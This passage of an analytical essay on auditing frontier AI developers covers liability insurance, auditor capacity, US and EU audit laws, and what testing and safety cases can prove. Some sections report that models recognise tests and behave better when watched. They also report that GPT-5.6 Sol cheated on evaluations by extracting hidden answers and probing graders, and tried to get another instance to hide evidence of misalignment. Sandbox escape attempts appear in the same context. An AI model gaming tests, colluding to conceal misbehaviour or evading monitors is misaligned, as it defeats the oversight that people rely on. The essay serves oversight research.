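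| | Insurer | Everyone affected, including the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the worst accident | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Average loss per year | $1 million | $100 million |
| Yearly benefit of halving the chance | $500,000 | $50 million |

An inspection that cost $5 million a year and halved the risk would be worth far more than that to the public, but it would save the insurer less than it cost. Raising the coverage limit would help, but insurers have only so much capital, and a fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims on the same day. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI's risks are systemic and global, unlike the local risks that insurers handle in the car industry.

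Insurers also set prices mainly from past claims, and there have been no catastrophic AI accidents. A market can still exist, as it does for US nuclear power. Plant operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents with one another, but Congress had to cap their total liability. An insurer owes nothing unless a court would hold the developer responsible, so the strictness of mandatory insurance depends on liability law.

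For the worst risks, it therefore looks more promising to have someone other than the developer appoint the auditor, and to have the auditor's work rechecked, than to rely on competition or insurance. Insurance could be a useful addition for smaller accidents, which are common enough for insurers to price.

### How many bodies can do the work

No public count of qualified auditors seems to exist. The same dozen or so names keep recurring in developers' announcements and evaluators' reports, and most of these organisations test models instead of examining companies. Some have published figures on their money or the time they get:

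| Organisation | Main work | Evidence of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomous abilities, risk reviews, incidents | About $71 million in commitments in six months; six staff with employee-level access at Anthropic |
| SecureBio | Biological risks | Four business days with Astra |
| FAR.AI | Manipulation by models, among other risks | A $500,000 grant for one team |
| Apart Research | Manipulation by models, among other risks | A $200,000 grant, with a six-month task force |

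METR announced its commitments on 14 August 2026. In October 2024, a group of philanthropists had promised about $38 million to METR and RAND together for a joint project to evaluate frontier models (RAND (2024)). METR has raised almost twice that amount on its own in half a year. Commitments can cover several years, so METR may not be able to spend the $142 million a year that this pace implies.

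METR's harder problem is hiring. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had been struggling to hire enough researchers despite the new money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If each of the six companies that signed the White House agreement wanted a resident team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 experienced people. Rotation would require more, since some would be waiting out a cooling-off period.

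The shortage gives METR some bargaining power, because a developer has few other credible organizations to turn to. It also creates a single point of failure, because METR's methods influence what several developers measure, and anything METR overlooks could be missing from all of their reports.

An auditor also has to protect what it learns. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in 2026 and later systematically probed its internet-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is a more attractive target than its size would suggest, and part of the new money will have to go on security.

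Homewood and colleagues suggest joint teams of accountants and evaluators. For now, these seem the quickest way to get more competent auditors, although they don't increase the number of people who understand the models.

### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, Illinois is the only US state that requires independent audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York does. The table compares the main laws and voluntary documents.

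| Text and status | Who is covered | What outsiders audit or assess | Who chooses them | What is public | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies if that is later |
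| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | Auditors that want state designation; no developer has to hire one | Risks of an AI system or model | The client | The state's criteria | In force 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Anyone who sells certain AI audits | The client's AI controls; the law regulates the auditor | The client | The register of auditors | 1 January 2029 |
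| New York RAISE Act, enacted | Large frontier developers | No independent audit | Nobody | The developer's framework and transparency reports | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice, voluntary to sign | Signatories with the most capable models | The models, with exceptions | The developer | Summaries, where needed to limit risk | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | The largest frontier developers | Management of catastrophic risk | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Not settled | Not law |
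| White House Accord, voluntary | Six signatories | Safety practices | The company | No duty to publish is apparent | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

In every row with an outside assessment, the client chooses the assessor. Lawmakers have so far tried to control the resulting conflict of interest by placing conditions on the auditor, and have not changed who appoints the auditor.

### Illinois's audit duty

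The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, sets several conditions for audits. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by working with an evaluator.

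The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff. The lead auditor must sign it.

Besides checking whether the developer kept its promises, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how it designates and empowers the senior people responsible for them. An auditor could use this requirement to examine whether a safety head can stop a release in practice, which is close to auditing part of a safety management system.

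The main gap is that the developer hires its auditor annually, and the text has no rule against replacing an auditor whose report the developer disliked. The ban on pay that depends on the audit's result covers only that year's fee. It is also unclear whether an audit firm may sell the developer other services, because the text does not define "financial interest".

Enforcement is also limited. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer redacts the report, explains the redactions as far as confidentiality permits, and sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million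 for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

Illinois could close much of this gap with two small changes. A fixed term would protect the auditor from being replaced after an unfavourable report, and giving the attorney general the right to read the full text would discourage unnecessary redactions.

### California, New York and the EU

Under California's SB 813, the state designates auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), but developers do not have to hire one. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designation. These must cover an auditor's expertise, its conflicts of interest and whether the developer controls it. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses. The agency must also set procedures for suspending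 an IVO that take into account misrepresentation, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

The governor signed the bill on 9 September, without an earlier provision that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. LawAI's essay describes the earlier version and mistakenly says that the bill failed. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives a developer some reason to buy an audit but less reason to look for a lenient one, because the other side can argue that the audit was poor.

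Like California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act requires published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. A developer may still commission an audit, but the Act gives nobody the right to see it.

NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them, while Koivula and Tlaie write that the code of practice specifies when independent assessments are required. Both accounts are defensible because signing the code is voluntary. A company that declines can show compliance with the Act in another way. A company that signs commits itself to independent external evaluation of its most capable models, with two main exceptions: when a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, and when the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, which is plausible while so few exist. The code's requirement covers tests of models, so meeting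 it does not produce an audit of the company.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would go furthest by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. The developers would typically still select and pay the IVOs, which is LawAI's main objection. An overseer that reads every report could at least compare the IVOs and identify any that never report problems.

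Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill with Lori Trahan, introduced it in July. In mid-September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and he hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed it in that form before 2028, Illinois's audit duty might never take effect, and the bill could delay audits if its own licensing system was not ready by 2028.

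### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page document sets out four layers of checks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and the White House's later statement. Internal controls monitor the models, an internal team makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the company, and an independent committee of the board reviews compliance.

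These layers resemble parts of an SMS, and the board committee is a sensible group to receive an auditor's report. But President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". A company that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would break a promise but not the law. If it told the public that it had complied, it might face a claim that it had misled consumers or investors.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then.

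This order is awkward because the auditor would arrive a month before the companies must have the standards in place, so it might begin without settled criteria. That could be an advantage if the auditor can say which proposed standards are too vague to check, but it would be a problem if a company wrote its standards around what the auditor had already found.

The White House's statement also says that the external auditor will "monitor model safety". Monitoring is a risk control, and the company should run it. If the auditor ran it, the auditor would have to judge its own work when the board committee asked whether the monitoring worked. The companies can avoid this by hiring one outside firm to help with monitoring and another to audit it, if two suitable firms are available.

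## Whether the evidence can show that a system is safe

If the hypothetical developer hired a competent auditor with no conflict of interest, opened all its records and received a favourable report on its SMS, many people would conclude that its coding agent is safe. Officials sometimes reason this way too. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

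The conclusion depends on three claims:

1. The auditor is right that the SMS works.
2. Companies with a working SMS have few serious accidents.
3. A particular model from such a company is therefore safe.

### Whether the SMS works

A sample of records can show that staff followed a procedure, but it is weaker evidence that the SMS finds and corrects hazards. A witness told Canada's transport committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that an SMS is only as effective as the underlying safety culture. The witness ranked companies that mostly look for ways around the rules lowest.

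An auditor can get better evidence by testing the SMS itself. With the accountable executive's consent, she could plant a harmless fault, such as a monitor that has stopped recording on one server. She would then see whether assurance staff find the fault, whom they tell and how long the repair takes. The test only covers the kinds of fault she thinks to plant.

A safety management system (SMS) can remain weak for years under a regulator's oversight. Australia has required its scheduled airlines to have an SMS since 2009. Yet several recent aviation investigations found significant problems in how organisations implement and use these systems, according to the *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates aviation, shipping and rail accidents.

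### Whether a working SMS prevents accidents

In an earlier review published by the ATSB, *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, Thomas (2012) searched seven databases for peer-reviewed journal articles published since 1980. To qualify, a study had to be in English and measure how an SMS, or part of one, affected safety. Of 2,009 articles, 37 qualified. Only five were about transport: three on aviation, two on shipping and none on rail.

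Most of the 37 studies had designs that cannot show cause and effect:

| Design | Studies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 1 | It did not measure safety outcomes |
| Comparison with a simultaneous control group | 17 | Safer companies may be more likely to adopt an SMS |
| Comparison without a control group | 2 | Something else may have changed |
| Measurements after the event only | 16 | There is no starting point for comparison |
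| Earlier systematic review | 1 | It found only 13 usable papers |

Eighteen of the studies relied on what people reported about safety in their own organisation. Managers who think well of their company may rate both its SMS and its safety highly, which would produce a correlation even if the SMS had no effect.

The other 19 used objective measures, such as injury rates. Fifteen of these covered ordinary workplace injuries, and most found benefits. Two studies, in manufacturing and chemicals, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified SMS. But the studies differed on which parts of an SMS mattered. In Thai construction, accident investigation, audits, control of subcontractors and safety incentives were associated with fewer accidents. In US manufacturing, the most important parts were hazard identification, tracking of hazard controls and health promotion.

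Only four studies compared objective data with rare catastrophic accidents, the kind that matters most for frontier AI, and their results were inconsistent. In the UK's offshore oil and gas industry, management commitment and health promotion were associated with lower accident rates. A US study found no real relationship between everyday safety and catastrophes, so having few minor incidents does not show that an AI developer is safe from a major one.

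The most awkward result for auditors comes from Hurst and colleagues, who used a standard audit tool in 1996 to assess safety management at hazardous sites in Europe. The scores predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous substances. The tool may have failed to identify a good SMS, or a good SMS may have made little difference, and the result alone cannot show which.

Thomas concludes in the opening summary that an SMS "does appear to reduce accidents", but says in the discussion that even the latest research cannot adequately answer the question. The discussion seems the better guide because most of the studies were weak.

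Catastrophes are too rare for most studies to count, so weak evidence that an SMS prevents them is not evidence that it has no effect. Suppose an SMS cuts a company's chance of a major accident from 1% to 0.5% a year, and researchers follow 50 companies with an SMS and 50 without one for ten years. On average, they would see 2.5 accidents in the first group and five in the second, but there is a 23% chance that the first group would have at least as many accidents as the second.

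Thomas also argues that some practices, like the use of parachutes, need no trial. For example, a company that wants to prevent a second accident has to find out what caused the first. This argument is good for accident investigation but much weaker for a complete SMS. Thomas warns that companies keep adding components and rarely drop any, which may leave too little money and attention for each.

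Supporters can also explain away any bad result. A 2006 review quoted by Thomas found that accidents had fallen less than expected after new rules required safety management. Most practitioners blamed companies for not adopting "effective" systems. They may be right, but if an SMS counts as effective only when accidents fall, no result could disprove the claim that effective systems prevent accidents. An auditor would then have to wait for the accident record to know whether an SMS was effective.

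The research therefore moderately supports the claim that an SMS reduces common accidents, but there is little direct evidence that it reduces catastrophes. Thomas suggests that the effort a company puts into the whole system may matter more than any single component. An auditor of an AI developer should so check the developer's staffing, its funding and how quickly it fixes problems, as well as whether each component exists.

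### The rule of three

A safety management system (SMS) covers everything a company does, so even strong evidence that it reduces accidents would not show whether a particular model is dangerous. The obvious way to find out is to test that model many times.

The formula for a sample of records also works for test runs. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the chance of *n* clean runs, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is 5%, then

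*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After *n* runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column shows how many failures a million runs would produce if the failure rate were 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million runs at that limit |
|---|---|---|
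| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The hypothetical agent makes a million runs a month, so 3,000 clean tests are compatible with almost 1,000 failures a month. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 0.16%. The tester would then need about 4,740 runs in total, with no second failure, to support a limit of 0.1%.

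Running three million tests would be expensive and slow. If each test took an hour and the developer ran 1,000 at once, the full set would take 125 days, and the developer would probably have released a newer model by then.

The same calculation applies to aircraft. To show by testing alone that they meet their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, aircraft makers would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight. They instead rely mainly on knowing how the aircraft's systems work, which AI developers mostly cannot do with their own systems.

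### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose 2% of the agent's real runs last more than a day, and it fails in 10% of these but never in shorter ones. Its true failure rate is then 0.2%. If every test lasts an hour, the agent will pass all of them, whether the developer runs 3,000 or three million.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a model it had trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, designed new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs. OpenAI found that better results on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Realistic tests can therefore help a lot, but OpenAI could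 write these tests only after the failures had occurred.

In a 13 November paper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives the example of a model that responds properly at first but gives harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

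Repeating similar tests adds less evidence than running the same number of different ones. If 3,000 runs use only 30 different tasks, the tester has learned a good deal about those tasks but much less about how the system would handle a new one.

### When the model recognises the test

People may behave better than usual when they know an inspector is watching. If a model behaves better when it recognizes that it is being tested, its good test results may not carry over to real use.

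Suppose the hypothetical agent recognises 90% of tests and always stays within its permissions when it does. In real use, and in tests it fails to recognise, it exceeds its permissions in 0.5% of runs. Of 3,000 tests, only the 300 or so that it fails to recognise could reveal a violation, so there is a 22% chance that all 3,000 will be clean. If the agent recognised none of the tests, that chance would be less than one in a million.

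If the agent recognises a share *a* of the tests as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate becomes about 3 / (*n*(1 − *a*)), where *n* is the number of clean runs. With 3,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.1% if the agent recognises none of the tests, 1% if it recognises 90%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. This correction requires an estimate of *a*, which is difficult to make if the agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

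In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models could distinguish tests from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The researchers asked the models to make the distinction, so the results don't show how often models did so unprompted or changed their behaviour as a result.

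The newest outside evidence is less exact. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment, but METR did not say how often. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to hide evidence of misalignment.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, since the company might then also detect something worse. If future models showed much less bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, because training might have taught them to avoid detection instead of making them safer. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot show which has happened, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

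### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR also tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. It gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

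| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. Each treatment also measures something slightly different. METR's usual treatment measures how well the model works within the rules, while someone worried about misuse might care more about what it can achieve by breaking them. Discarding the attempts is not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

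METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

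These scores measure ability rather than safety, but a safety test has the same problem when a model does something the test's designers did not expect. If an agent asks a colleague for a password instead of stealing it, the tester has to decide whether that is a failure. An auditor should therefore ask for the scoring rules that were set before the test and for the results under any reasonable alternative rules.

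### The concerns of safety engineers

Testing is only a small part of how engineers justify trust in an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare this approach with AI practice. Both have long experience of critical systems and were among the first to propose structured safety cases, though they describe themselves as outsiders to AI. They warn that AI assurance may address the wrong risks, use inadequate methods, or make claims that are not explained to the public.

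Analysts can assess the wrong risks if they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. The safety of software depends on where it runs and who uses it. US authorities therefore certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but certify software only as part of a specific aircraft. A general-purpose AI model is used in many settings, so an analysis of the model alone can miss hazards that arise in a hospital or a power station. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers analyse a range of representative uses in detail, because small harms can become intolerable when millions of people use the same system.

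They also write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that software met its specification. The errors came earlier, when engineers defined what the system had to do and which hazards it had to survive. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, engineers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor, a mistake that even perfect testing against the wrong requirements would have missed.

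Developers rely on tests of a model's outward behaviour because they cannot inspect how it reaches its decisions, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such tests deliver "very low confidence", and argue that trying harder with ordinary methods is not enough when a failure could be catastrophic.

They distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that judgment. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that an agent fails once in a million runs. If she is wrong, it fails once in a thousand. The average rate is

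0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000051,

or about 51 failures in a million runs. Nearly all the expected failures come from the 5% chance that she is wrong. A developer in this position would gain more from checking the assessor's assumptions than from making the agent ten times better on the same tests.

One proposed remedy is to rely less on the model by adding a guard, a simple, well-tested component that checks or limits what a complicated one does. Operators can monitor a reactor from a few measurements, such as pressure and temperature, without following every process in the core. Similarly, a network filter can limit which addresses an agent can reach to a short list, but it can't detect whether the code the agent writes is harmful.

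None of the company or national frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby had examined mentioned such designs. OpenAI has since moved toward them. In November 2026, it described layers of sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers around its models in training, and said it considered training without live internet access the responsible approach.

### How a safety case handles doubt

A safety case combines tests, guards and procedures in one argument. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that such cases can help developers demonstrate safety to the people who decide about deployment, though questions remain about how to write them. The hypothetical developer might start by claiming that the agent enters a forbidden network in fewer than 0.1% of runs, citing 3,000 tests without a failure as evidence.

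Bloomfield and Rushby would separate what the developer measured, 3,000 clean tests, from what it wants to conclude about real use. To draw that conclusion, the developer needs a reason to think that the tests resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby call an explicit doubt about such a step a "defeater". For example, the agent may have recognised the tests, the logs may have missed an escape, or the developer may have updated the agent since. The developer must answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

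This approach, called Assurance 2.0, is meant to counter complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Under it, an argument is complete only when its reviewers cannot think of any new information that would change their judgment. For a frontier model, an honest reviewer could almost always think of some, so the method is more likely to produce a good list of unresolved doubts than a proof of safety.

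In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on safety engineering in older industries to criticise how AI researchers currently make safety cases about alignment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide what risk is acceptable before anyone can judge a safety case.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

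On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI doubts that it can make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring during training, but not internal or public deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That is a large omission, since a model that was safe in a closed training environment could behave differently once it has access to an employee's files and passwords.

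By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before its public release. This extends the idea beyond training. OpenAI also described that month's embedded assessments as "complementing our safety cases", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, so outside assessors may be able to test some of the claims.

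In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang co-led the safety cases programme before OpenAI dismissed the three of them. They also say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. If so, that is a serious problem for safety cases, which depend on staff raising doubts.

### What an outside reviewer could check

OpenAI's guidelines are specific enough for an outsider to test parts of them. The checks and doubts in this table are suggestions.

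| Claim in the case | What a reviewer could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | Submit known cheats to the software that grades the model | Cheats that nobody has discovered |
| Automated graders cannot see the model's reasoning | Inspect the code and settings | Whether the model hides its reasoning for another reason |
| The model rarely recognises tests | Compare the measured rate with the threshold that blocks training | Recognition that the model does not express |
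| The sandbox contains the model | Have a recent checkpoint try to escape, under supervision | What a later checkpoint could do |
| Nobody can alter the records | Try to change a stored transcript | Events that the system never recorded |
| A serious alert pauses the run | Trigger a test alert and time the pause | Harm that raises no alert |
| Named leaders approved the run after hearing objections | Read the signed approval and ask the objectors whether it describes their views fairly | Objections that staff kept to themselves |

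If OpenAI chose the threshold for recognising tests after seeing the model's results, it could have chosen one that the model already met. A reviewer should ask when OpenAI chose the threshold, why it chose that level and what it did when a model exceeded it.

thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that all of them together would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is that a developer lists the dangers it knows about and treats the list as complete. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This seems right for the same reason that aviation investigates near misses. A sandbox that blocked 100 escape attempts held 100 times, but the model tried to leave 100 times.

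### What an audit can expose

Sceptics can accept all these checks and still think that audits do harm. Scholl fears that audits will create a false sense of safety when auditors compete for clients. A reader commenting on his essay adds that even an auditor with no reason to be lenient can inspect only part of a model, whereas the credit rating agencies could have read every loan.

The strongest reply is that an auditor needs much less evidence to disprove a claim than to support it. Suppose the hypothetical developer says that its monitor catches at least 99% of escape attempts. The auditor stages 100 attempts, and the monitor misses six. If the claim were true, the chance of missing six or more would be less than 1 in 1,000, so she can confidently reject the claim. If the monitor had caught all 100, she could have concluded only that it probably misses fewer than 3% of attempts.

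Many claims about a company's practices are even easier to disprove. If a developer says it monitors every run, an auditor can disprove this by finding the log of a single unmonitored run. The auditor doesn't need a theory of how the model thinks or an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Similarly, METR could not produce a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, but it could show that the model cheated and describe how.

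This reply works only if the developer makes claims specific enough to be disproved and the auditor can publish what she finds. It also does not fully answer Scholl's objection, because people may read "we found no false claims" as "the model is safe". The auditor can make that mistake less likely by listing the claims she tested, the result that would have disproved each one, and the claims she could not test.
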